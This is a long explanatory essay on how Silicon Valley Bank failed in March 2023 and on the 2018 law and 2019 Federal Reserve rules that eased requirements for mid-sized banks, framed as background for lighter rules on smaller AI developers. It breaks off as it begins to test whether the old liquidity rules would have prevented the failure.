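# Size-tiered bank regulation, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, and lessons for lighter rules on smaller AI developers

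## How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Size-tiered bank regulation sets a bank's safety rules by its size, so that small banks meet fewer requirements than large ones. American regulators call this "tailoring". Congress in 2018 and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 2019 eased the rules for mid-sized banks on the grounds that the failure of such a bank would not endanger the financial system. In March 2023 one of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) of Santa Clara, California, failed in two days, and the government responded with emergency powers meant for threats to the whole system. Legislators now face a comparable choice about whether smaller developers of advanced AI models should have lighter duties than the largest ones.

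Most of the public record comes from official inquiries. The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own, usually called the Barr review, seven weeks after the collapse, under Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The cover letter opens with "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" and also criticizes the Federal Reserve's own supervisors. In September, the central bank's inspector general published the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023), which the law requires when a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. The central bank later hired an outside firm, Starling, to review the same events. The notice announcing this work, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, says that internal staff produced the first review with little time and a limited scope. Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision,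 announced Starling's initial findings on 18 September 2026.

### SVB's balance sheet

The St. Louis Fed's *Interest Rate Risk, Bank Runs and Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives the basic picture of a bank: it borrows from savers and lends to people and smaller firms whose creditworthiness the savers would find costly and risky to judge for themselves. A deposit is therefore a debt of the bank, and usually one that the customer can call in at any moment. The loans and bonds that the bank buys with the money are its assets. Whatever remains after subtracting the debts from the assets belongs to the owners, and this remainder is the bank's equity, or loosely its capital. In the winter before its collapse SVB looked roughly like this, in billions of dollars:

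| What SVB owned | | What SVB owed, and the remainder | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds to hold until maturity | 100 | Deposits | 166 |
| Bonds available for sale | 21 | Other debts | 27.5 |
| Loans, cash and the rest | 88 | Equity | 15.5 |
| **Total** | **209** | **Total** | **209** |

The table combines figures from slightly different dates. The total comes from the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Barr review. The $21 billion is the amount of bonds the bank sold in March 2023. The deposit figure, from the Federal Reserve OIG, is from the eve of the run, and the equity figure is from the end of 2022. The OIG also put the held-to-maturity bonds at 46 percent of a $217 billion balance sheet in March 2022, or about $100 billion. "Other debts" and "loans, cash and the rest" are the amounts that make each column add up, and nothing below relies on them.

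Capital absorbs losses. SVB's equity was about 7.4 percent of its assets, so a larger percentage fall in their value would have made the bank insolvent, meaning it owed more than it owned. Liquidity, by contrast, is a bank's ability to pay out the cash its customers want today. A solvent bank can run out of cash if its money is tied up in thirty-year mortgages, and an insolvent bank can keep operating for years if its customers don't withdraw their money.

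Deposit insurance exists to stop depositors from withdrawing their money all at once. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account ownership, so customers below the limit can ignore rumors about their bank. Customers above it have good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble, because the bank pays early withdrawals in full and late ones only out of what remains. If enough of them leave, the bank has to sell assets quickly at whatever price buyers offer, and the losses leave it short of capital as well as cash. Such a run can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

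The government oversees banks through regulation and supervision. Regulation consists of written rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to assets. Supervision is the work of examiners, who study a particular bank, rate it and press it to fix the problems they find. The Federal Reserve's Board in Washington writes the rules and designs the supervisory programs. SVB's examiners came from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the State of California. The Federal Reserve stresses in the Barr review that examiners do not run banks. SVB's managers made its daily decisions, and its board of directors was responsible for overseeing them.

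### A bank for start-ups

SVB opened in 1983 and spent nearly 40 years serving technology firms, life-science firms and the venture capital funds that invest in them. In October 2022, it said it banked nearly half of the venture-backed technology and life-science companies in the United States. Unlike a household, a start-up raises a large sum at once, deposits it and spends it on salaries over a year or two. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, examiners noted as early as March 2019 that relying on these customers made the bank's funding concentrated and potentially volatile at short notice.

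While interest rates sat near zero and investors poured money into technology, SVB kept receiving large deposits. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $100 billion in 2020 and more than $200 billion in 2021. Deposits grew from $103 billion to $191 billion in 2021 alone. Companies with tens of millions of dollars in the bank were far over the $250,000 deposit insurance limit, and at the end of 2022 about 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured. Boldrini and Carletti note in *Crisis Preparedness in the Era of Digital Banking*, a commentary on digital runs, that the ten largest depositors held $13.3 billion, about 8 percent of the $166 billion total and nearly as much as the bank's entire equity.

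SVB's customers had just raised large sums and did not need loans, so the bank put most of the new money into bonds. Its securities grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021. Nearly all the growth was in US Treasury bonds and mortgage-backed securities from government-linked agencies, which carry almost no risk of default. But the price of a long bond is very sensitive to interest rates, and about 65 percent of the bonds that SVB meant to hold to maturity had more than five years to run.

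### How a rate rise cuts a bond's price

Take a bond that pays $15 a year for ten years and then returns $1,000. When the going rate of interest is 1.5 percent, it is worth exactly $1,000. Now suppose the going rate rises to 4 percent. New bonds pay $40 a year, and nobody will give $1,000 for an old one that pays $15. The price falls until the old bond, too, yields 4 percent a year to its buyer. That price is the value today of each future payment, discounted at the new rate:

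Price = 15/1.04 + 15/1.04² + … + 15/1.04¹⁰ + 1,000/1.04¹⁰

The ten interest payments are worth about $122 and the final repayment about $676, for a total of roughly $797. The holder has lost a fifth of the bond's value even though the borrower has not missed a payment. Most of the loss comes from the bond's long maturity. A five-year bond on the same terms would fall to about $889, and a one-year bond only to $976, because its owner gets the money back soon and can reinvest it at 4 percent.

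Unlike Treasury bonds, mortgage bonds last longer when interest rates rise, because homeowners with cheap loans stop refinancing them. This happens just when the bondholder would prefer shorter bonds.

The benchmark interest rate rose from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent in December. Longer-term rates rose less, but SVB had bought most of its bonds when rates were near their lowest.

### Losses that stayed out of the accounts

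Porter (2023), of the consultancy Secretariat Advisors, describes how accountants value a bank's bonds according to what the bank intends to do with them. A bond that the bank plans to trade soon appears at market value, and changes in its price count toward profit or loss. An "available-for-sale" bond also appears at market value, but changes in its price go into a separate line of equity instead of the income statement. A "held-to-maturity" bond stays on the books at its original cost, with a small yearly adjustment, whatever its market price. The bank can use this last label only if it intends to keep the bond until maturity and is able to do so. The capital rules for a bank of SVB's size were more lenient than these accounting rules, because they let the bank leave losses on available-for-sale bonds out of its regulatory capital as well.

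This treatment has a reasonable justification. The Treasury will repay $1,000 when the ten-year bond matures, however low its price falls before then, so an owner who holds it to maturity never has to book the $203 loss. Counting every fluctuation in bond prices in a bank's capital would make sound banks look weak for no good reason. But a bank that waits still bears the loss gradually, because it earns 1.5 percent for ten years while it may have to pay its depositors closer to 4 percent. It can also keep the bond only if depositors don't withdraw so much money that it has to sell.

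SVB's held-to-maturity bonds grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $98 billion in 2021. A fall of about 16 percent in the value of a $98 billion portfolio would equal the bank's entire equity of $15.5 billion, and the ten-year bond in the example fell by 20 percent. Starling's reviewers concluded that SVB's unrealized losses on its securities exceeded its capital, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. The published accounts still showed $15.5 billion of equity, but none would have remained if the securities had been valued at market prices.

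It is not clear that SVB was therefore insolvent. Deposits that pay little or no interest become valuable to a bank when rates are high, and if its customers stay, the bank can recover through its earnings over several years. SVB's viability therefore depended on how long depositors would leave their money there. The Federal Reserve OIG found that SVB's managers seem to have assumed their depositors were loyal, and the bank's supervisors assumed the same.

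### What management did as rates rose

A bank can measure its exposure to interest rates in advance, and SVB did. Its board had set limits on long-term interest rate risk, and the bank had breached them on and off since 2017 because it held long-term bonds while its depositors could withdraw their money at any time. According to the Federal Reserve, management dealt with the breach in April 2022, a month after rates began to climb, by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank.

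A hypothetical example shows how a bank can reduce its measured interest-rate risk by assuming that deposits will stay longer. Suppose a bank has assets and deposits of $100 each, and rates rise by two points. If the assets have a duration of five years, they lose about $10 in value. If the bank assumes its low-interest deposits will stay for two years, the value of what it owes depositors falls by about $4, leaving it $6 worse off. If it assumes they will stay for four years, that value falls by $8, so the measured loss is only $2, even though the bank itself is the same. Federal Reserve staff called SVB's assumptions "counterintuitive". Higher rates give customers more reason to move their money, and SVB's customers were start-ups whose new funding was drying up.

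Over the same period SVB removed interest rate hedges. These are contracts, commonly swaps, that gain value when rates rise and so offset part of the loss on the bonds. They also tend to reduce income while rates stay low. In the first half of 2022, SVB's managers believed higher rates would raise the bank's net interest income, which is what it earns on assets minus what it pays for funding. By October they were telling supervisors to expect net interest income to fall in the fourth quarter.

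SVB also repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would have enough cash in a crisis, after stricter standards required it to run them from July 2022. Management was slow to arrange more funding, never arranged all of it, and switched to less conservative assumptions. The directors were poorly placed to object because the updates they received did not properly highlight the liquidity problem until November 2022. One director told supervisors that year that controls always lag growth. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, regardless of risk.

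SVB's own decisions, and not just rising interest rates, caused its failure. Every bank with long bonds lost money on them in 2022, but SVB combined an unusually large bond portfolio with depositors who were unusually likely to withdraw their money. It also removed protection against rising rates as the risk grew, and twice eased the assumptions in a test it was failing.

### 8 to 10 March 2023

SVB had been losing deposits for most of a year before the run. Deposits fell from more than $200 billion at the end of March 2022 to about $166 billion just before the collapse. To raise cash, the bank sold bonds from its available-for-sale portfolio. Selling held-to-maturity bonds would have cast doubt on that label and could have forced the bank to mark down the rest of that portfolio.

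On Wednesday, 8 March, its parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. It also planned to double its term borrowing to $30 billion and raise $2.25 billion of new capital from investors. The plan was financially defensible, though late, but announcing it was disastrous. When a bank sells government-backed bonds at a loss to raise cash, people start to ask about the bonds it has not sold. The Federal Reserve OIG counts management's poor communication among the causes of the outflow. The capital raise failed, and investigators for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) criticized how the share sale was prepared. The auditor, KPMG, had relied on outdated data when it signed a comfort letter, a document that vouches for a company's figures during an offering.

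The run came on Thursday. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, by the inspector general's count, from a bank with $15.5 billion in equity. More than $40 billion left the bank, within roughly eight hours according to Boldrini and Carletti. Management expected to lose over $100 billion more on Friday, which would have brought the total to about 85 percent of all deposits. The Federal Reserve cites estimates that Wachovia lost about $10 billion over 8 days in 2008 and Washington Mutual $19 billion over 16 days. In dollars per day, SVB lost deposits on Thursday more than 30 times as fast as either bank.

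Federal Reserve staff name several triggers for the run: anxiety about the technology sector, the prospect of action by credit rating agencies, and withdrawals by venture investors and start-ups who acted together because they knew one another. This coordination matters more than the share of deposits that were uninsured. If a thousand firms each hold $50 million at a bank, some will leave on any bad day even if they are unrelated, but they may all leave on the same morning if the same few dozen funds advise them.

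The Federal Reserve lends cash to banks against collateral through its discount window, so a bank can raise money on its bonds without selling them and booking the loss. But the bank has to sign the agreements and move the collateral into place beforehand. SVB had not tested its capacity to borrow from the discount window in 2022, and it lacked suitable collateral and operational arrangements when it needed them.

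It is somewhat uncertain how much this lack of readiness mattered. Starling's reviewers listed it among the vulnerabilities that combined to cause the failure. Federal Reserve staff had judged in 2023 that better preparation would probably not have saved SVB, though it could have made its end more orderly. The figures support the staff's judgment. SVB's held-to-maturity bonds were worth less than $100 billion and it had raised about $21 billion by selling its other bonds, but customers wanted to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. SVB could also have pledged loans, but lenders discount those heavily and need time to review them.

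California's regulator closed the bank on Friday, 10 March, and appointed the FDIC as receiver. By Sunday evening the government had promised to protect every depositor, including those with deposits far above the insurance limit. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $20 billion, then cut the estimate to $16.1 billion in May.

### Did social media speed the run?

Federal Reserve staff wrote in the Barr review that SVB's customers, "fueled by social media", had withdrawn their money in a coordinated manner. The main academic support for this idea is *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, by Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023). They collected tweets about publicly traded banks, about 5.4 million of them from the start of 2023 to 14 March (Fortune, 2023), and searched for clusters of words associated with bank runs (American Banker, *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank.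 Are other banks at risk?*).

The central test in *Social media as a Bank Run Catalyst* compares how much attention banks drew on Twitter before the run with how their share prices moved during it. The third of banks with the most prior exposure lost 6.6 percentage points more of their market value than the others, and neither losses on securities nor uninsured deposits explained the gap. Banks with more exposure also tended to have larger outflows of uninsured deposits in the first quarter. Measuring exposure before the run is sensible because a bank in trouble attracts tweets, so a simple count during the crisis would confuse cause with effect. The paper also reports that, hour by hour, more intense conversation about a bank predicted losses on its shares, most of all at banks with weak balance sheets.

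For SVB itself, an article in The Conversation relies on the timing of tweets. It separates tweets that used the stock ticker "SIVB", which investors favor, from tweets that used the bank's ordinary name. The ticker tweets jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time (6 a.m. in California) on 9 March, as the share price fell. The general discussion started about two and a half hours later.

Starling's review suggests the opposite. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Charles River Associates, which carried out this part of the work, ruled out social media as the trigger and saw no sign that it had sped up the withdrawals. In support, The Tribune reports that 96 percent of the social media discussion of the run appeared after the failure had become inevitable. The strength of this evidence depends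 largely on when the analysts judged the failure to be inevitable. If they chose late on 9 March, when the $40 billion had already left, the figure is strong evidence that the discussion followed the withdrawals. If they chose the announcement on 8 March, the figure shows much less, because a bank that is certain to fail can still fail faster or slower. The Federal Reserve had not released the full report when Bowman spoke, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first installment as mostly an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

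A tally also gives a joke on Friday afternoon the same weight as a well-known investor's warning on Thursday morning, and the remaining 4 percent could include every post that prompted a withdrawal. The academic study uses share prices, which do not measure withdrawals, and quarterly deposit figures, which cannot show what happened hour by hour. Its best evidence therefore concerns how fear spread to other banks after SVB was in trouble. Public posts also leave out the emails, calls and group chats through which venture investors talk to the founders they fund.

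The two findings conflict less than the headlines about them. Cookson and his co-authors make a good case that Twitter worsened the trouble at other banks, and nothing in the Charles River result, as reported, contradicts that. The consultants are probably right that Twitter did not start the run at SVB. Barr himself had moved some way in this direction by December 2023, when he said that social media and digital banking had contributed to the rapid escalation but were not the underlying source of the vulnerability (quoted in GARP 2024). It is still unclear whether public posts made the run on Thursday worse. Finding out would take hourly withdrawal records matched to what each depositor had read.

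## The 2018 law and 2019 rules that sorted banks by size

SVB entered 2018 with just over $50 billion in assets. At the time, section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress had passed the act in 2010 as its main response to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A bank holding company is a parent company that owns one or more banks, as SVB Financial Group owned SVB, and the threshold applied to the assets of the whole group.

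These "enhanced prudential standards" covered capital, liquidity, risk management and exposure to any single borrower or trading partner. Large banks also had to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could be wound down in bankruptcy without a rescue. The Federal Reserve had to run an annual stress test to estimate whether each bank's capital would survive a severe recession. The purpose, according to the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, was to prevent or mitigate risks to the country's financial stability. Congress used size as a rough way to identify banks whose trouble would spread.

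The law's reach depended on corporate form as well as size. It covered holding companies, so a bank without one fell outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* describes how Zions, a bank above the $50 billion line, got rid of its holding company in 2018, reportedly to escape the stricter standards. The move required approval from a council of federal regulators, which granted it after finding no significant risk that Zions could threaten financial stability.

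### What Congress changed in 2018

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, often called S. 2155, passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31 on 14 March 2018 and the House by 258 to 159 on 22 May. NYU's *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted* gives these counts and describes the support as substantially bipartisan. President Trump signed the bill on 24 May. Most of its provisions concerned mortgages, small banks and consumer credit, but Section 401 changed the size thresholds for large banks.

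The enhanced standards still applied automatically to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. They also applied to any global systemically important bank, whatever its size. These are the banks, such as JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, whose failure regulators believe would most endanger the world's financial system.

For banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, the law ended almost all of the enhanced standards on the day it was signed, though publicly traded companies still had to have a risk committee on the board. The Congressional Research Service counted five domestic firms in this group as of September 2018: Silicon Valley Bank, Synchrony, Comerica, E*TRADE and New York Community Bancorp.

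For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, the standards stopped applying by default 18 months later, in November 2019. The Federal Reserve still had to run stress tests on these banks "on a periodic basis". It could reimpose any of the other standards, on one bank by order or on a group of banks by rule, if it found the standard appropriate and considered the banks' riskiness, complexity, activities and size.

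Before the 2018 law, a bank with $150 billion in assets faced the full set of standards unless the Federal Reserve eased them. Afterward, the Federal Reserve had to justify applying almost any of them. Congress allowed it to do so either to protect financial stability or to promote the "safety and soundness" of the bank itself, which is the ordinary purpose of bank oversight. The Federal Reserve could therefore have kept strict liquidity rules for a $150 billion bank simply because the bank would be safer with them.

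Section 401 also stated that it did not limit bank regulators' power to supervise a bank or take enforcement action against it, so banks no longer subject to the enhanced standards still had examiners.

### What the Federal Reserve chose in 2019

The Federal Reserve's board voted on its new framework on 10 October 2019. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2019), Richard Clarida, a vice chair, asked staff which parts the law required and which were at the board's discretion. A staff member replied that Congress had raised the minimum from $50 billion to at least $100 billion and had let the board decide how to apply standards to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Lael Brainard, a governor who later voted against the framework, pointed out that the framework also eased rules for banks between $250 billion and $700 billion. Staff answered that this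 work had begun before the law and was consistent with it.

Congress released banks below $100 billion from the stricter rules and required "periodic" stress tests for those between $100 billion and $250 billion. It also made tailoring mandatory by changing "may" to "shall" in section 165. The Federal Reserve decided that "periodic" meant every two years. It also chose the measures of risk and their cut-offs, decided which liquidity rules would still apply to mid-sized banks, and stopped requiring resolution plans from most banks under $250 billion. All of the relief for banks above $250 billion was the Federal Reserve's choice.

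The board could not reasonably have left all its rules for these banks unchanged. Congress had just passed a law evidently meant to give them relief, and Jerome Powell, the chair, told the meeting that Congress had "charged the Board with tailoring" its rules for them. Still, the law allowed much stricter rules than the ones the board adopted.

The vote produced two rules. The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) established the categories and the enhanced standards for each. *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (Federal Register, 2019), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the other federal banking agencies, applied similar categories to the main capital and liquidity rules.

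### How the sorting worked

The procedure took five measurements of a bank, and Federal Reserve staff gave the board a reason for each:

- Total assets indicate how much damage a failure would do, and larger banks are also harder to manage.
- Cross-border activity makes a bank more complex to run and harder to wind down.
- Short-term wholesale funding, broadly money from firms and financial institutions that can leave quickly, exposes a bank to runs. The measure weights different kinds of funding, so a dollar of funding can count for less than a dollar.
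- Nonbank assets, such as those of a securities dealer, bring risks that ordinary banking does not.
- Off-balance-sheet exposure covers commitments such as undrawn credit lines, which can drain capital and cash in a crisis.

A US bank on the global list goes into Category I. Any other US bank with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity goes into Category II. Of the remaining banks, those with at least $250 billion in assets go into Category III, as do smaller ones with at least $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure. Any other bank with at least $100 billion in assets goes into Category IV. A bank with less than $100 billion in assets has no category, regardless of the other measures.

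The table sets out the main duties, as staff described them at the meeting.

| | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements from the bank's own risk models | Yes | Yes | Mostly removed | No |
| Unrealized losses on available-for-sale bonds reduce regulatory capital | Yes | Yes | Bank may opt out | Bank may opt out |
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every year | Every year | Every year | Every two years |
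| Company-run stress test with public results | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full | Full | Full with $75 billion or more in short-term wholesale funding, otherwise 85 percent | 70 percent with $50 billion or more in short-term wholesale funding, otherwise none |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Resolution plan for US banks | Every two years | Every three years | Every three years | None |

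The liquidity coverage ratio, or LCR, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover its net outflow of funds in an assumed 30-day crisis. Regulators prescribe how fast each kind of funding would leave. If the formula gives a net outflow of $40 billion, a bank under the full rule needs $40 billion of liquid assets, a bank at the 85 percent setting needs $34 billion, and one at the 70 percent setting needs $28 billion. A Category IV bank with $49 billion of short-term wholesale funding needs none under this rule, but it would need about $28 billion if that funding rose to $50 billion.

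That bank would still have to run an internal liquidity stress test and hold a buffer of liquid assets based on the result, but it would design much of the test itself.

Section 165 directs the Federal Reserve to avoid sharp jumps in its standards "to the extent possible". Powell asked about these "cliff effects" at the meeting. Staff replied that the framework was meant to give banks a reason to reduce their risk, and that banks might therefore cluster just below a threshold. They added that the Federal Reserve would average each indicator over four quarters. Averaging prevents a bank from changing category because of one unusual quarter, but it does not make the jump smaller, and it delays a fast-growing bank's entry into the stricter category.

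Michelle Bowman, then a governor, asked how supervisors would treat a bank with $97 billion in assets. Michael Gibson, the director of supervision, said examiners would ask about the bank's preparations if it planned to grow past $100 billion, but not if it planned to stay below. This approach relied heavily on the bank's own growth forecast.

### Where SVB landed

SVB moved through most of the framework's size categories in under five years. As a smaller bank, it ran its own stress test every year from 2014 to 2018, according to the Federal Reserve's Barr review. The 2018 law ended that requirement. In early July 2018, the Federal Reserve gave SVB more time to comply with certain prudential requirements. Four days later, its general statement on the new law superseded the extension.

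SVB became a Category IV bank in 2021, when its assets, averaged over four quarters, passed $100 billion. At the end of 2022 it had about $209 billion in assets, well short of $250 billion. More than 98 percent of the group's assets were in the bank itself, so its nonbank assets cannot have been much above $4 billion. Its weighted short-term wholesale funding reached an average of $50 billion only that December. Since SVB was still in Category IV, its cross-border activity and off-balance-sheet exposure must also have been under $75 billion.

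SVB was therefore not subject to an LCR when it failed. Reaching $50 billion of wholesale funding would have made it subject to the 70 percent version, but only from the last quarter of 2023. It had also used the opt-out for unrealized losses, and its holding company did not have to file a resolution plan. The bank itself did have to file one under a separate FDIC rule, which the 2018 law did not change, and it did so in December 2022.

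None of the five measurements covered growth, customers concentrated in one industry, or losses from rising interest rates, which were the most unusual things about SVB. The funding measure came closest to a warning, but SVB only just reached its $50 billion mark, even though the bank's deposits were several times larger and almost all uninsured. The measure's weighting works tolerably for an ordinary bank, but it made SVB's deposits look much more stable than they were.

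The 2019 rules also removed a test that would have subjected SVB to the strictest capital and liquidity requirements. Previously, those requirements applied to a bank with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion of foreign exposure on its balance sheet. SVB's foreign exposure had been above $10 billion since the second quarter of 2020. The new framework's cross-border test uses a different measure and starts at $75 billion. For SVB, this change by the regulators mattered at least as much as the statute's increase in the asset threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, although a bank facing the old test might have kept its foreign business smaller.

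### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of tailoring had a serious argument about the burden of the old rules. Before 2019, a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets went through six stress tests every two years, four run by the bank and two by the Federal Reserve. The new rules reduced this to one every two years. Federal Reserve staff said the internal models that larger banks had to use for capital calculations required "an extensive resource investment by both firms and supervisors". Checking such models at a plain lending bank leaves examiners less time for more serious risks.

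The competitive argument follows from the fixed part of these costs. If a compliance program costs $50 million a year at any large bank, that is 0.05 percent of assets at a bank with $100 billion and 0.0025 percent at one with $2 trillion. Identical duties can therefore favor the largest banks, whose failure worries regulators most, and may push regional banks to merge to spread the cost. The argument is strong for modeling and paperwork, but weaker for the LCR, which mostly requires a bank to own safe assets in proportion to its funding.

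The third argument was that regional banks run a simpler business. Staff told the board that the banks being exempted from the LCR had traditional balance sheets and were "largely funded by stable deposits". They also said that the domestic banks that would no longer have to file resolution plans generally had simpler legal structures, and that regulators had found no deficiencies in their earlier plans that needed fixing.

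This was a reasonable description of the tier in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's list of likely Category IV banks includes Fifth Third, KeyCorp, Regions, M&T and Huntington, which take deposits from households and local businesses across several states. SVB was not on the list because it still had less than $100 billion in assets. The regulators wrote rules to fit the banks then in the tier, but size was the only entry requirement, so a bank with a very different business could grow into the tier and get the same relief.

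Randal Quarles, then vice chair for supervision, defended the rules mainly by arguing that they changed little. He said capital requirements would fall by "a few tenths of a percentage point" and liquidity requirements by a couple of percent, with no reduction for the eight giant banks in Category I. Staff estimated that capital would fall by about 0.6 percent of risk-weighted assets for Categories III and IV, and total liquidity requirements by about 2 percent for banks over $100 billion. Quarles also argued that regulators could review resolution plans less often because banks' legal structures, once simplified, would change only slowly, and regulators could still ask for more information whenever they needed it.

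The small averages were probably right, but they were a poor guide to the risk from any one bank, because an average over dozens of banks can hide a large effect on one of them. Staff also based their capital estimate on conditions at the time and warned that the effect on individual banks could vary with the economy. For example, the opt-out for unrealized losses makes almost no difference while bond prices are steady and the most difference after a sharp rise in interest rates, when investors most want to know how much capital a bank has left. A bank's balance sheet can also change quickly even if its legal structure changes slowly, as SVB's growth showed.

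Powell also asked how the Federal Reserve would monitor Category IV banks in the years between stress tests. Staff answered that supervisors would still review each bank's capital planning every year. Under the lighter rules, the Federal Reserve thus relied on supervisors to notice problems that the less frequent tests missed.

### Brainard's dissent

The rules passed four to one. Brainard (2019), in *Statement by Governor Lael Brainard*, explained why she opposed them. People have often cited her since as having foreseen SVB's failure, which is partly true.

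Brainard had supported relief for community banks and voted for the changes that the 2018 law mandated, so she was not against tiering. A year earlier, in *Statement on Proposals to Modify Enhanced Prudential Standards for Large Banking Organizations* (Brainard, 2018), she had said she hoped to support revised standards for "noncomplex" domestic banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In both years she objected that the Federal Reserve had gone beyond what the law required. She saw little benefit in weakening safeguards before they had been through a full economic cycle, at a time when large banks were profitable and lending freely.

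Her strongest point concerned liquidity. She wrote that in the 2008 crisis, two banks in the $100–250 billion range came under so much strain that other banks had to take them over, and that the failure of a bank of roughly $300 billion caused substantial spillovers. (She did not name the bank, but the description fits Washington Mutual.) She argued that even banks without complex businesses tend to get into trouble because they run short of cash, and that the trouble spreads quickly. She added that a takeover by one of the largest banks had become less plausible, so the failure of even a $100–250 billion bank could cost the deposit insurance fund a great deal.

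Brainard calculated that the rules would cut LCR requirements by $167 billion for domestic banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. That cut equaled nearly 9 percent of those banks' combined assets of $1.9 trillion. For banks with $250 billion to $700 billion in assets, the cut would be $34 billion, or about 2 percent of their combined assets.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the staff's estimate that total liquidity requirements would fall by only 2 percent. If $201 billion were 2 percent of the total, the total would be about $10 trillion, which is far too high. The likeliest explanation is that staff counted everything banks had to hold, including the buffers from their internal stress tests, while Brainard counted the LCR alone. If a bank has to hold much the same assets under its internal test, removing the LCR changes the total very little. Brainard responded in a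 footnote that the internal buffers do not give outsiders the same "clarity and verifiability". At the meeting she described the LCR as simple, visible and standardized. SVB's case supports her on this point, since its managers changed the assumptions behind their internal test, which they could not have done with the LCR's formula.

Much of the dissent was about other things, including a long passage on the US branches of foreign banks. Her warning about unrealized losses reads today like a description of SVB, but it was about larger banks, those with between $250 billion and $700 billion in assets. She recalled that investors in the crisis had stopped trusting regulatory capital as a measure of solvency because it left these losses out. She did not mention uninsured deposits, rapid growth or the old $10 billion foreign exposure test.

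### The Congressional Budget Office's estimate

Before the law passed, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, assessed the version that the Senate Banking Committee had approved. The CBO concluded in *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (5 March 2018) that the change in thresholds would leave fewer assets under enhanced regulation and so "increase the likelihood" that a firm with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets would fail.

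The CBO also thought the increase was slight. It estimated the added net cost to the FDIC at $28 million over the ten years to 2027, and expected fees on banks to recover most of that later. It estimated that the thresholds provision as a whole would add $460 million to the deficit, nearly all of it from lost supervisory fees. The bill would have stopped the Federal Reserve from charging banks with less than $250 billion in assets for their supervision, at a net cost to the government of $470 million. Savings of $38 million on the Federal Reserve's regulatory work would partly offset the provision's costs.

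The $28 million is an average over many possible futures, most without a failure and a few with a very expensive one. Ignoring the fees, a rise of about 1 in 575 in the chance of a loss the size of SVB's, $16.1 billion, would add roughly $28 million to the average. SVB's failure five years later does not prove the estimate wrong, because unlikely events do happen. But it does show how little a legislature can learn about this kind of risk from a budget score. A small chance of a very large loss appears in the table as a smaller amount than supervisory fees. The score also counts only costs to the federal budget, so it leaves out harm to other banks and to businesses that lose access to their money.

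Both sides could cite the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report. Senator Bernie Sanders accurately quoted its sentence on bank failure in his office's release, *CBO: Bank Deregulation Bill Would Lead to More Bailouts*. He also warned that a 1 percent fall in a bank's capital ratio can raise its chance of failure by up to 60 percent. That figure was the top of a range that began at 5 percent, and the CBO used the midpoint, for a different part of the bill that changed a capital rule for custody banks. Senator Sherrod Brown was less accurate in the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown Statement On CBO Score Of S.2155, The Dodd-Frank Roll Back Bill*. He said the finding was about "a Wall Street or global megabank" and attributed the bill's entire $671 million effect on the deficit to the higher risk of failure. The CBO's sentence about the thresholds concerned regional banks, and most of the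 $671 million came from fees and from other parts of the bill.

The deficit estimate soon changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* reports that the CBO scored the final law as reducing the deficit by $23 million over ten years. The reduction came from a provision that required the Federal Reserve to transfer $675 million of its surplus to the Treasury, largely money that the Treasury would have received later. The thresholds provision still added to the deficit in the final score.

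## Whether the old rules would have prevented the failure

The argument over whether the 2018 and 2019 changes caused SVB's failure usually starts from a calculation in the Barr review. Federal Reserve staff applied the rules from before the changes to SVB's actual balance sheet. The calculation shows which rules that balance sheet would have broken and by how much, but not how several years under those rules would have changed the bank. Staff warned that SVB might have held different assets. Critics of the review mostly compare the size of the shortfalls with the size of the run, while its defenders mostly think that SVB would have become a different bank.

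### SVB's liquidity coverage ratio

The liquidity coverage ratio is a simple fraction:

LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of assumed stress

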